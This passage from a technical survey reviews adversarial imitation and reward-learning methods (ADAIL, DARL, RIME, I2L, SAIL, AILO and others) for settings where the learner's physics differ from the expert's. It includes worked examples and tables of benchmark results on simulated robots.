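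At the junction with reversed steering, the expert's command "left" is wrong for the learner, but DRBC and BE-DROIL copy it at any radius. A learner that knows its own steering and has inferred that the expert wanted to be at home can work out that it should command "right". Joint estimation should outperform both methods whenever the best action changes in this way, provided that the learner knows $T^L$ and the recordings are rich enough to separate what the expert wanted from what it believed.

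In the example with a safe alternative, a cloned policy gambles just as ordinary MCE IRL does. Joint estimation does not reliably fix this, because the expert's choices cannot show that the safe state is better than the bad one.

One could combine the two strategies by inferring a reward as Wei and colleagues do and then planning with it against a set of dynamics around an estimate of $T^L$. None of these papers tests this combination. Wei and colleagues left the physics unchanged, and the robust cloning papers compare their methods only with other imitation methods that learn no reward, so these results cannot show how much the dynamics must change before inferring a reward works better than imitation without one.

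## Randomizing the dynamics while the reward is learned

Guarding against the worst member of an uncertainty set requires finding that member, and dynamics randomization avoids this search. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as mass, friction or gravity from ranges set by the designer, and the learner has to act under them. Robotics researchers train controllers this way because they do not know the exact physics of the real machine and hope that it falls within the ranges.

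Randomizing the dynamics in ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the reward fixed. In adversarial imitation, the reward comes from a discriminator trained on the same varied data as the policy, so randomization changes the reward as well. This can keep the reward from depending on the dynamics, but it can also leave the discriminator unable to provide a useful reward.

### How a reward absorbs the dynamics

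Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, describe the mechanism for a deterministic environment, where action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the same next state $T(s,a)$. A discriminator that receives only states and actions can still learn the shaped reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi\big(T(s,a)\big)-\Phi(s)$$

The reward network does not take the next state as input, but its hidden layers can learn to predict it. The reward then has the same defect as the shaped reward at the junction with reversed steering, because it still gives an action the same score after the action's effect has changed.

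Suppose the learner trains under many values of gravity. The same action in the same state then leads to different next states, so no function of the state and action alone can predict them all. A reward that depends only on the state and action can therefore contain a shaping term only if the expected value of $\Phi(s')$ is the same under every sampled gravity, which rules out most choices of $\Phi$.

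This argument assumes that the discriminator has examples of good behaviour under each gravity. If the expert demonstrated under only one, the discriminator has no such examples for the others.

### Telling the expert apart by its physics

Suppose the learner trains with ten body masses, one of which is the expert's, and each mass produces recognizably different movements. Even if the learner behaves perfectly with every mass, only a tenth of its data resembles the expert's. The best possible discriminator outputs $1/(1+0.1)\approx 0.91$ on that tenth and 0 on the rest. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is about 2.4 with the expert's mass and 0 with the other nine, however well the learner moves. The learner cannot choose its mass, so in nine episodes out of ten the reward gives it no signal to learn from.

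*ADAIL*, by Lu and Tompson (2020), identifies this as the main obstacle to adversarial imitation when the dynamics vary. Any discriminator that perfectly separates expert data from learner data stops guiding the policy, which *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) attributes to gradients close to zero.

Wider randomization makes the learned reward less likely to encode one environment's dynamics, but it also helps the discriminator distinguish the learner from an expert recorded in a single environment. One remedy is to remove information about the dynamics from the discriminator's input. Another is to record an expert in every training environment.

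### ADAIL: one expert, many practice environments

Lu and Tompson assume that expert demonstrations come from one environment, because collecting them in many environments with known physics is often infeasible. But the learner has a simulator that can generate an environment for any dynamics code $c$, such as a pair of values for gravity and friction.

In each round, the algorithm draws a code $c$, builds the environment and runs the policy $\pi(a\mid s,c)$, which takes the code as an extra input. The discriminator then trains to distinguish this data from the expert's. A second output of the same network trains to predict $c$ from the state and action. A gradient reversal layer sits between this output and the layers it shares with the discriminator. It leaves the signal unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. The second output therefore gets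 better at predicting the dynamics, while the shared layers learn to make that prediction harder. If this works, the features that reach the discriminator contain little information about the physics.

At test time, a separate network, trained on practice data with known codes, estimates the code from a single transition $(s,a,s')$. For cases where the relevant parameters are unknown or have overlapping effects, Lu and Tompson also propose a version that needs no labels. In this version, one network compresses a transition into a code, and a second network must reconstruct the next state from the code, the state and the action. They tested this version only on Half-Cheetah with varying friction.

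The approach assumes, as Lu and Tompson state, that features of behaviour and features of the dynamics are only loosely coupled. The light and heavy cars violate this assumption because a discriminator must distinguish between them to determine when a driver should brake.

#### What the experiments isolate

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Lu and Tompson varied the force of the push between −1 and 1, where a negative value reverses the controls, and recorded the expert with the force set to 1. GAIL with randomized dynamics failed whenever the force was negative. ADAIL balanced the pole equally well with positive and negative forces. Its performance collapsed when the researchers fed the policy random codes.

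This is good evidence for giving the policy a code, but it does not test the discriminator. GAIL's policy received only the current state, which does not reveal which way the controls work, so no reward could have taught it to handle both cases. It is also unclear why ADAIL's reward worked with reversed controls, where the expert's commands are wrong. One possible reason is that $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so when an episode ends as soon as the pole falls, a learner collects more reward simply by keeping the pole up.

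The test of gradient reversal used GAIL with randomized dynamics on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The average return was 2,160 without reversal and 2,454 with it. The standard deviations were 612 and 431, both larger than the difference between the averages, so the benefit is uncertain.

Lu and Tompson also varied friction and the horizontal component of gravity for Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant, with 16 demonstrations for each robot. On Half-Cheetah, ADAIL matched the expert in the expert's own environment and kept working across the range, while GAIL with randomized dynamics fell short of the expert even there. In a harder test, they excluded a block of settings around the expert's environment from training. A policy that received the true parameters still worked in most of the excluded block, though somewhat less well. The network that estimates the parameters was less accurate there, and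 the policy that relied on it did worse.

ADAIL returns a policy and a dynamics estimator. Lu and Tompson did not use the trained discriminator to train another policy.

### DARL: a discriminator with little information about the next state

Luo and colleagues do aim for a reusable reward. Their method, DARL, encodes the state and the action separately into vectors $z_s$ and $z_a$, which are the discriminator's only inputs. A joint encoder could compute the next state and pass it to the discriminator. Training also penalizes the *mutual information* between $z=(z_s,z_a)$ and the next state $s'$. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

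Computing mutual information exactly is intractable here, so DARL trains a network $q(s'\mid z)$ to predict the next state and adds this penalty to the encoders' loss:

$$\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(s'\mid z)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(\tilde s'\mid z)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde s'$ is a next state drawn at random from the same batch of data. The penalty falls when the encoding predicts the true next state no better than it predicts a random one. The weight $\eta$ must be chosen carefully because the next state closely resembles the current one. An encoding that contained nothing about the next state would contain almost nothing about the current state, so the discriminator could not judge anything.

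DARL also addresses discriminator forgetting, a problem unrelated to physics. The discriminator trains against the current policy, so as the policy improves, the discriminator gets worse at scoring poor behaviour. Luo and colleagues saved the discriminators from a GAIL run on Half-Cheetah and applied them to data from every stage of another policy's training. The late discriminators gave *higher* rewards to poor behaviour than to good behaviour. A new policy starts out poor, so such a reward is misleading from the start of training. DARL saves a discriminator every 5 rounds over 500 rounds and averages the saved discriminators' rewards.

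*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports a related result for a simulated humanoid. It froze the policy at different points in training, kept training the discriminator, and found that the range of the discriminator's scores differed greatly between those points.

#### Testing the reward under new gravity

Luo and colleagues learned each reward in one environment from 8 expert trajectories. They then trained policies from scratch in an environment whose gravity switched among 20 values between about half and nearly twice the normal strength. Because they randomized gravity after learning the reward, DARL addresses reward transfer, as AIRL does.

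They scored each reward by its consistency, the share of policy updates for which the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether the return went up or down:

| Reward from | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, trained on all past data | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

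The policies trained on DARL's reward also came close to those trained on the true reward, and learned faster. Policies trained on the other rewards mostly failed to learn. A weakness of the consistency scores is that Luo and colleagues computed each reward's score on the policies trained on that reward, so the rewards were not scored on the same behaviour.

Much of the gap between DARL and GAIL has little to do with the change in gravity, because GAIL's reward could not train a new policy to the expert's level in the original environment either. One would expect this from a discriminator that no longer separates bad behaviour from good. Keeping the averaged discriminators and setting $\eta=0$ gives a cleaner test of the information penalty. On Half-Cheetah, this version could train a policy under the original gravity but not under the changed ones, which is direct evidence that the reward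 depended on the dynamics and that the penalty helped to remove that dependence.

AIRL may also be able to do better than its scores suggest. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm paired with it. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from fresh data, and training the new policy with soft actor-critic, which reuses old data. Luo and colleagues used PPO for both.

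The best $\eta$ for DARL ranged from 0.0003 for Hopper and Walker to 1 for Ant, and someone without the true reward would have no obvious way to choose it. On Hopper in the original environment, DARL did better with no penalty. When the researchers changed joint damping as well as gravity, policies trained on DARL's reward for Ant earned much less than the policy GAIL originally learned, transferred without retraining. They suspect that Ant's 111 state variables make it hard to separate out the dynamics.

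### RIME: an expert in every practice environment

Chae and colleagues avoid the problem of a single expert by recording several. Their method, RIME, uses $N$ sampled environments, each with its own expert, for example one with 50 percent of normal gravity and one with 150 percent. The learner practises in all of them, with the aim of finding a single policy that also works for gravities in between. Unlike ADAIL's policy, this policy receives no information about the dynamics, because Chae and colleagues consider them too hard to estimate when there are many correlated parameters.

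A learner trained only under normal dynamics, with demonstrations from experts in three environments, was more robust than ordinary GAIL but still failed when the test dynamics moved away from normal. RIME therefore varies the training environments as well as the experts.

#### Why pooled occupancies are a poor target

Chae and colleagues argue that the one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancies, on which GAIL relies, does not hold with $N$ environments. They note that their single conservation law for the average occupancy has $N$ times as many unknowns as equations, so one policy might correspond to many occupancies.

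The count omits the separate conservation law that the occupancy obeys in each environment. With those equations included, each policy has exactly one average occupancy $\bar\rho$. Since the learner uses the same policy in every environment, one can recover the policy from $\bar\rho$ as $\pi(a\mid s)=\bar\rho(s,a)/\sum_b\bar\rho(s,b)$ in every state it visits.

The guarantee fails because the experts are $N$ different policies, and in general no single policy can reproduce their pooled occupancy. Suppose that sixty metres before a bend, the heavy car's expert brakes and the light car's expert does not. A policy that imitated the pooled recordings would brake there half the time in either car. The heavy car would then sometimes leave the road, which neither expert did.

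#### The objective and its shortcut

RIME compares action choices instead of occupancies:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\frac1N\sum_i\rho_\pi^i}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^N\lambda_j(s)\,D_{JS}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_E^j(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

$\rho_\pi^i$ is the learner's state occupancy in environment $i$, $\pi_E^j$ is the policy of expert $j$, and the weights $\lambda_j(s)$ sum to 1. $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions that GAIL uses to compare occupancies. Chae and colleagues prove that this objective is equivalent to training $N^2$ discriminators $D_{ij}$, one for each pair of practice environment $i$ and expert $j$.

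Training $D_{ij}$ requires the actions that expert $j$ would take in the states that the learner visits in environment $i$, but the recordings contain only the states that the expert visited. Chae and colleagues first tried cloning each expert and using the clone's actions in the learner's states. In a test with a single environment and ten random seeds, the learner usually either matched the expert or failed completely. It failed because the clones chose bad actions in states outside their training data.

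They then tried importance sampling, which uses the recorded pairs but weights each by $\rho_\pi^i(s)/\rho_E^j(s)$, so that each expert state counts in proportion to how often the learner visits it. This ratio is hard to estimate in a continuous state space. Setting it to 1 gave almost the same results as using an estimator, and RIME uses 1.

The shortcut undoes part of the derivation. With the exact ratio, the best discriminator is $\pi_E^j/(\pi+\pi_E^j)$, which depends only on the choice of action. With the ratio set to 1, it is $\rho_E^j/(\rho_\pi^i+\rho_E^j)$, a comparison of occupancies again, so it can once more tell the learner from an expert by the states they visit. The practical difference from occupancy matching then lies in how RIME combines the discriminators. In environment $i$, the learner's reward is

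$$r_i(s,a)=\min_j\big[-\log\big(1-D_{ij}(s,a)\big)\big]$$

so at every step the learner has to satisfy the expert it currently resembles least. Chae and colleagues compare this with OMME, a variant that picks the least similar expert once for each environment, on average over all steps.

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, criticize worst-case rules of this kind for concentrating on whichever group of recordings has the largest loss, even if the loss comes from a quirk unrelated to the task. They add that such rules generalize only to mixtures of the training settings.

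#### Results

Chae and colleagues tested four MuJoCo robots with 50 trajectories from each expert. They trained at 50 and 150 percent of normal gravity, or added a third environment at 100 percent, and then tested each policy at 21 gravities from 50 to 150 percent. The table gives the mean return over these tests and the lowest return:

| Method | Hopper, 2 environments | Hopper, 3 environments | Ant, 2 environments | Ant, 3 environments |
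|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 / 2,332 | 3,164 / 2,316 | 4,402 / 3,910 | 4,291 / 3,485 |
| OMME | 2,020 / 1,354 | 2,879 / 2,261 | 3,788 / 2,715 | 3,689 / 2,092 |
| GAIL on pooled data | 1,798 / 959 | 2,905 / 2,290 | 3,614 / 2,857 | 3,882 / 3,432 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,130 / 649 | 799 / 448 | 2,334 / 1,989 | 2,189 / 1,129 |

With two environments, RIME leads by a wide margin on Hopper, and its mean return is about 78 percent of what the experts earned under their own gravities. The gap between RIME and OMME shows how much performance depends on choosing the least similar expert at each step.

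The third environment helped pooled GAIL far more than it helped RIME. On Hopper, pooled GAIL's mean return came within about 8 percent of RIME's, and its lowest return almost equalled RIME's. RIME's advantage is therefore clearest when few environments are available, which is also when it is most useful, because each environment needs its own expert.

More environments did not always improve RIME. On Ant, adding a third lowered both the mean and the lowest return. Chae and colleagues also tried a fourth on Hopper and found that performance tended to improve with each added environment, though not every time. The worst-expert rule may explain this, because each added expert is one more that an action has to satisfy.

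Other tests were mostly favourable to RIME. When gravity and mass both varied and there were experts only at the four corners of the range, RIME scored 3,043 on Hopper against 1,636 for pooled GAIL. With only 5 trajectories from each expert, its return on Hopper under varying gravity fell to 2,323, but its return on Ant did not fall. With state-only demonstrations, it still did well on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker, but every method failed on Ant. Chae and colleagues take the state-only results as a sign that RIME recovers the experts' preferences over states, but a trained policy's returns cannot establish that.

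RIME's reward would also be awkward to reuse. Each discriminator belongs to one practice environment, so an environment with a new gravity has none. By the end of training, the discriminators have trained against a good policy, and Luo and colleagues' experiment suggests that they would misjudge a policy that is just starting to learn. Villin and colleagues also record experts under several dynamics, but they do so to narrow down the reward itself, and they choose which dynamics to record next.

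### Randomized physics in humanoid robots

Researchers who build walking robots now routinely combine an adversarial reward with randomized physics. They usually start from the adversarial motion prior of *AMP* (2021), in which a discriminator compares the robot's movements with recorded motion clips. Its output serves as a learned reward for moving naturally, and the designers write the task rewards by hand, such as one for walking at a commanded speed.

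- *CoRe-MoE* (2026) trains a humanoid to cross varied terrain while the simulator varies mass and friction. The adversarial reward has a weight of 0.25, against 2 for following the commanded speed and 3 for staying upright.
- *Booster Lab* (2026) randomizes contact, motors, trunk mass and terrain, and pushes the robot at intervals. It also starts episodes from recorded poses, which keeps the learner's data close enough to the expert's for the discriminator to remain useful.
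- *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses 127 clips of human walking, adapted to a robot with 29 joints, and applies the same randomization in every condition it compares.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results, in *ADP*. Their discriminator uses physical quantities, such as momentum and the forces on the feet, over a short time window. The reference data comes from a simplified model that treats the robot as one rigid body. After sudden pushes that changed the robot's speed by 3 metres per second, their policy stayed upright in 91.4 percent of simulated trials, compared with 73.4 percent for a motion prior based on joint movements. The physical robot also recovered from pushes, but Lee and colleagues did not measure this systematically.

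Lee and colleagues' tests of the window length show the danger of recognizing the expert by its physics. The success rate was 91.4 percent with a window of 8 time steps and 33.6 percent with 16. They attribute the drop partly to the larger input and partly to timing differences between the simplified model and the full robot, which a longer window exposes.

Lee and colleagues applied the same randomization to every method they compared, as did the study of passive walking, so neither shows how much the randomization contributed. Lee and colleagues also evaluated only the trained policy and did not use the finished reward to train another policy under different physics.

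Other work has reused adversarial or similar rewards, but for new tasks. *ASE* (2022) froze its discriminator after a first phase of training and used it to keep a simulated character's movements natural while the character learned new tasks. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and Shi, 2025) trained a motion prior once and used it as a fixed reward for many tasks.

### Robust policies and transferable rewards

| Method | Expert's environment | Learner's environment during training | What the experiments tested |
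|---|---|---|---|
| ADAIL | One | Many | The policy |
| RIME | $N$ sampled | The same $N$ | The policy |
| ADP | Simplified model | Randomized simulator | The policy |
| DARL | One | The same one | The reward, with new policies under 20 gravities |

Nearly all the evidence for randomization concerns policies. It is fairly strong for simulated robots whose physics stays within the training range, and RIME has the most thorough comparisons. The evidence for transferable rewards comes mainly from DARL, which learned its rewards without randomization.

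Ovinnikov and colleagues come closer to testing whether varied training data produces a better reward. They learn a reward from several groups of demonstrations and penalize it for depending on features whose link to expert behaviour changes from group to group. New policies trained on this reward did better under altered dynamics than policies trained on rewards learned without the penalty. The experts in these experiments had different preferences but the same dynamics, though Ovinnikov and colleagues note that the method would also apply to demonstrations from different dynamics.

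The missing experiment is to learn a reward while the physics varies, freeze it, train a new policy on it under physics outside the training range, and compare that policy with one trained on a reward learned in a single environment. It would need DARL's averaging or something like it, since otherwise a failure could come from the discriminator's forgetting rather than from the dynamics.

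## Matching the states the expert visited

Most of the discriminators described so far compare state-action pairs, which penalizes the heavy car for braking earlier than the light one. The methods in this section ignore the expert's actions and compare the states the two agents visit. They can therefore learn from state-only demonstrations, such as motion capture recordings.

### From actions to transitions

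In 2018 Faraz Torabi, Garrett Warnell and Peter Stone proposed GAIfO, the version of GAIL that Viano and colleagues extended under the name GAILfO. It compares pairs of consecutive states:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E(s,s')}[\log D(s,s')]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi(s,s')}[\log(1-D(s,s'))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

The learner may choose any action that has the same effect as the expert's. This works well if the two share an environment, but if their dynamics differ, the learner may have no such action. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* gives the example of an expert that crosses a grid diagonally and a learner that can move only horizontally or vertically. The learner can visit every cell on the diagonal, but it cannot reproduce any of the expert's steps.

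### A walk along a line

A smaller version of the example shows the effect of removing transitions from the comparison as well. An expert walks along a line two cells at a time and visits cells 0, 2 and 4. The learner moves one cell at a time and visits 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, measures how far apart the walks are.

The expert's transitions are 0→2 and 2→4, and the learner's are 0→1, 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4. They have none in common, so the distance is 1, its maximum. The states do overlap:

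| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's share of time | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Learner's share of time | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Absolute difference | 2/15 | 3/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 2/15 |

The differences add up to 12/15, so the distance is 0.4.

A perfect discriminator on transitions outputs 0 for every transition the learner makes, so the reward $-\log(1-D)$ is 0 whether the learner walks forward, walks back or stands still. A discriminator on states outputs $\frac{1/3}{1/3+1/5}=0.625$ in cells 0, 2 and 4, which gives a reward of 0.98 there. If the learner stands still in cell 0, the discriminator's output falls to 0.25 in that cell and rises to nearly 1 in cells 2 and 4, so the learner gets a higher reward for moving to those cells.

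### What a set of states leaves out

State matching ignores the order of the visits. A learner that starts in cell 4 and walks back to 0 is also at distance 0.4 from the expert. Liu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *State Alignment-Based Imitation Learning*, give the example of an expert that runs 100 cycles of a movement while the learner runs 10 slow ones, though both spend their time in roughly the same states.

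State matching can also reward a learner for moving slowly. If the learner on the line pauses for one extra step in each of cells 0, 2 and 4, it spends a quarter of its time in each, and its distance from the expert falls from 0.4 to 0.25. With ten steps in each of those cells, the distance falls to 0.06, so the slowest walk matches best. Letting the recording run on after the expert arrives removes this incentive. If the expert's recording has 20 states, 18 of them in cell 4, the direct walk's distance is 0.1, and pausing once at the start raises it to 0.15.

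Adding velocity to the state recovers some of the lost information but brings back the original problem. On the line, the expert's velocity is always 2 and the learner's is always 1, so they share no states and the distance returns to 1. A simulated robot's state usually includes its joint velocities, so matching its states may be only slightly less strict than matching its transitions. State matching has limits even with well-chosen states, and the next section describes a maze where it fails.

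### The learner's own best attempts as the expert

Gangwani and Peng wanted to use AIRL without the expert's actions. AIRL's discriminator contains the policy's probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, so every example it receives must include an action. Their method, I2L, gets these actions by using a small set of the learner's own trajectories in place of the expert's.

A lower bound justifies the substitution. MCE IRL fits a function $f$ by making it large on the expert's state-action pairs, relative to a normalizing constant. Suppose $f$ changes by at most $L$ when its input moves by one unit, and let $\tilde\rho$ be the occupancy of the substitute expert. Then

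$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f(s,a)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[f(s,a)]-L\,W_1(\rho_E,\tilde\rho)$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the states in the line walk, it is 0.4 cells. The bound holds because moving probability by an average of $W_1$ changes the average of $f$ by at most $L\,W_1$. One can therefore improve the expert's objective by fitting $f$ to the substitute and moving the substitute closer to the expert.

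Each round of I2L has four steps:

1. The learner acts in its own environment and records new trajectories.
2. A critic network trains to give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to the substitute's. Its score may change by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the largest possible gap between the two average scores equals $W_1$.
3. Each new trajectory gets the critic's average score over its states. The substitute is a buffer of five trajectories, and a new one replaces the worst of them if its score is higher.
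4. AIRL treats the buffer as the expert, and the policy takes a small step on the resulting reward.

The bound applies to state-action pairs, but the critic in step 2 compares only states because the recordings contain no actions. When the dynamics differ, comparing only states is an advantage, because the expert's actions would be the wrong target for the learner.

I2L also prevents the discriminator from recognizing the expert by its dynamics. Its AIRL discriminator compares the learner with the learner's own earlier behaviour, and both were generated under $T^L$. The expert's recordings are used only to rank the learner's attempts. The drawback is that the buffer can only contain what the learner has already tried.

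Gangwani and Peng gave the learner one demonstration of 1,000 states. They halved gravity, doubled the robot's density or tripled its joint friction, and averaged 8 runs of 5 million steps. The table compares GAIfO and I2L with and without the change in gravity:

| Robot | GAIfO, same dynamics | I2L, same dynamics | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,082 | 5,240 | 1,518 | 4,155 |
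| Walker | 3,122 | 4,107 | 2,995 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 2,751 | 1,683 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 3,320 | 594 | 1,617 |

GAIfO's return fell by 70 percent on Half-Cheetah and 83 percent on Ant, but by only 4 percent on Walker. I2L's return fell less on Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Ant, although it still halved on Ant.

The experiments also included GAIL with a discriminator that receives single states instead of transitions, but this change did not make it robust. On Half-Cheetah with doubled density, its return fell from 5,974 to 923, while I2L's fell from 5,240 to 3,975. On Hopper with tripled joint friction, its return fell from 2,130 to 810, while I2L's fell from 2,751 to 2,084. So I2L's advantage must come from the substitute expert and not just from comparing states.

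I2L learns a function $f(s,a)$, but $f$ describes which actions the buffer's trajectories favour under $T^L$. $f$ has the same weakness as AIRL's reward on state-action pairs, and Gangwani and Peng used it only to train the learner's policy.

### Local and global alignment

Comparing all the states visited loses the order of the visits. Liu and colleagues' method, SAIL, addresses this by adding a target for the next step to that comparison.

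The local part has two networks. The first predicts the expert's next state from the current one. The second is an inverse dynamics model, trained on random movements in the learner's own environment, that predicts the action most likely to lead from a state to a desired next state. Together they give an action for every state, which SAIL turns into a narrow bell curve of actions, $p_a(a\mid s)$. On the line, the first network would predict cell 2 from cell 0. The learner has never jumped two cells, so the inverse model has to extrapolate and would probably output a step forward.

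The global part is a Wasserstein critic $\phi$ on states, as in I2L, but here it provides the reward directly:

$$r(s_t,s_{t+1})=\frac1T\Big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}[\phi(s)]\Big)$$

where $T$ is the length of the trajectory. The policy maximizes this reward with PPO, minus a penalty $\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_a)$ for departing from the suggested actions.

A two-state example shows why the local part is necessary. From either state, the agent can stay or switch, and the expert always switches. The expert spends half its time in each state, but so does an agent that flips a coin at every step, so matching how often each state is visited cannot distinguish them. AIRL cannot represent the expert's preference either, because its reward has the form $\phi_1(s)+\psi(s')$, a function of the current state plus a function of the next. Favoring a switch from state 1 requires $\psi(2)>\psi(1)$,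 which contradicts the $\psi(1)>\psi(2)$ required to favor a switch from state 2. Liu and colleagues compare the example to the cyclic motion of a running robot. In their tests on Half-Cheetah and Humanoid without a dynamics mismatch, the global part alone did worse than the local part alone, and the combination did best.

They then changed the learner's body while the expert kept the standard one:

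| Learner | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, front legs at 3/4 length | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 | 3,306 |
| Ant, 2 times the density and motor gearing | 551 | −1,089 | −62 | 5,608 |
| Ant, 1/10 of the density | 4,937 | −972 | −626 | 4,335 |
| Swimmer, first link shorter and last longer | 249 | 228 | 283 | 288 |
| Swimmer, 2.5 times the density | 256 | 255 | 301 | 286 |
| Swimmer, 1/20 of the density | 278 | −4 | 68 | 343 |

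SAIL was the only method that worked on all six. However, the results for GAIL and AIRL on Ant are not evidence about dynamics mismatch, because in the same paper GAIL never scored above 340 on the unmodified Ant and AIRL scored below zero, while SAIL reached 5,989 with 50 demonstrations. Gangwani and Peng's state-based GAIL reached 3,217 on that robot with a single demonstration, so the low scores probably reflect shorter training or poor tuning. Cloning is the more informative comparison. It beat SAIL on the light Ant, where the expert's actions evidently still worked, and fell far behind on the two Ants where those actions led to dangerous states. Liu and colleagues do not state how many demonstrations they used in these tests.

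SAIL is also sensitive to $\beta$, the weight on the noise in its next-state predictor. The predictor is a variational autoencoder, a network that passes a compressed version of its input through random noise. The noise makes predictions from neighbouring states similar, which steers a learner back towards the expert's path after it drifts. On the heavy Ant, the final return was 5,208 at $\beta=0.1$, 1,921 at 0.01 and 1,503 at 0.15. Replacing the autoencoder with an ordinary network gave −62. A user without the true reward would have no direct way to find the right value of $\beta$.

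SAIL returns a policy. Its critic $\phi$ is a function of the state and could in principle serve as a reward, but Liu and colleagues did not train a second policy on it.

### An advisor for each of the expert's states

SAIL uses the expert's next state as its target even if the learner cannot reach it. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* instead targets the closest next state that the learner can reach. Its method, AILO, trains a second policy, the advisor, in the learner's environment. For every state in the recordings, the advisor picks the action that leads closest to the expert's next state.

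Measuring "closest" takes some care. The natural objective is the log-probability of the advisor's transition under the expert's distribution. If the expert never made that transition, the value is minus infinity, so all the advisor's options look equally bad. AILO replaces it with a score from random expert distillation. One network keeps fixed random weights, and another trains to copy its outputs on the expert's transitions. The copy is accurate near those transitions and poor far away, so the score

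$$r_{RED}(s,s')=\exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\|f_{copy}(s,s')-f_{random}(s,s')\|^2\big)$$

falls gradually with distance. From cell 0 on the line, the step to cell 1 should score higher than standing still because it is closer to the expert's 0→2.

The advisor learns what to do only in the expert's states, so it has no training in cells 1 and 3, where the learner will end up. AILO therefore trains the learner by adversarial imitation to match the target occupancy $\rho_E(s)\,\pi_a(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_a$ is the advisor. The learner has to take the advisor's actions in the expert's states and learn on its own how to return to those states from anywhere else. In nine tests on three robots, the advisor alone achieved between 7 and 66 percent of the expert's return, and the learner achieved between 50 and 84 percent.

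AILO trains the advisor by reusing the learner's own data, because training it directly would require placing the robot in each of the expert's states. It weights each step by $\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_a(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$, using a classifier to estimate the first ratio. These weights are likely to be least reliable early in training, when the learner rarely visits the expert's states.

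The experiments covered five robots, with 50 expert transitions each (1,000 for Humanoid) and six runs per setting. The learner had twice the expert's mass, half its gravity or twice its joint friction. The table shows returns as a share of the expert's return in its own environment, averaged over the three changes. VAIL is a version of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use, and here it compares single states. The last column gives results for a policy trained on the true reward under $T^L$.

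| Robot | GAIfO | VAIL | I2L | AILO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Walker | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Hopper | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ant | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Humanoid | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

AILO had the best average on every robot, but the individual results varied. It was best or tied for best in 7 of the 15 settings, I2L in 5, GAIfO in 3 and VAIL in 1. On Ant with half gravity, AILO earned 2 percent of the expert's return, while a policy trained on the true reward earned 75 percent. A good gait was therefore possible in that setting, but none of the imitation methods learned one.

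The comparison of VAIL with GAIfO comes closest in these experiments to a direct test of matching states against matching transitions. VAIL did better in eight settings, worse in six and the same in one. The two methods also restrict the discriminator differently, so this is weak evidence that states are the better target.

A simpler method, behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), infers the expert's missing actions with an inverse dynamics model and then clones them. It did much worse, averaging 14 percent of the expert's return over the 15 settings. It beat AILO only on the heavy Ant and, by a few points, on the Ant in half gravity.

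AILO's reward network takes states and actions as input, and the paper uses it only to train the learner. Another way to handle unreachable transitions is to give less weight to the demonstrations that contain them, which a later section covers.

### Differentiating the mismatch with respect to the reward

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) makes the reward its main output, whereas I2L, SAIL and AILO produce a policy, and any reward they learn is a by-product. It writes the learner's state distribution as a function of the reward $r_\theta(s)$ and computes how to change the reward to move that distribution towards the expert's.

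The calculation starts from the older maximum entropy formula, in which a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps has probability proportional to $p(\tau)\,e^{\sum_t r_\theta(s_t)/\alpha}$. Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the environment contributes, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. Let $\eta(s)$ be the number of times a trajectory visits state $s$. Differentiating gives

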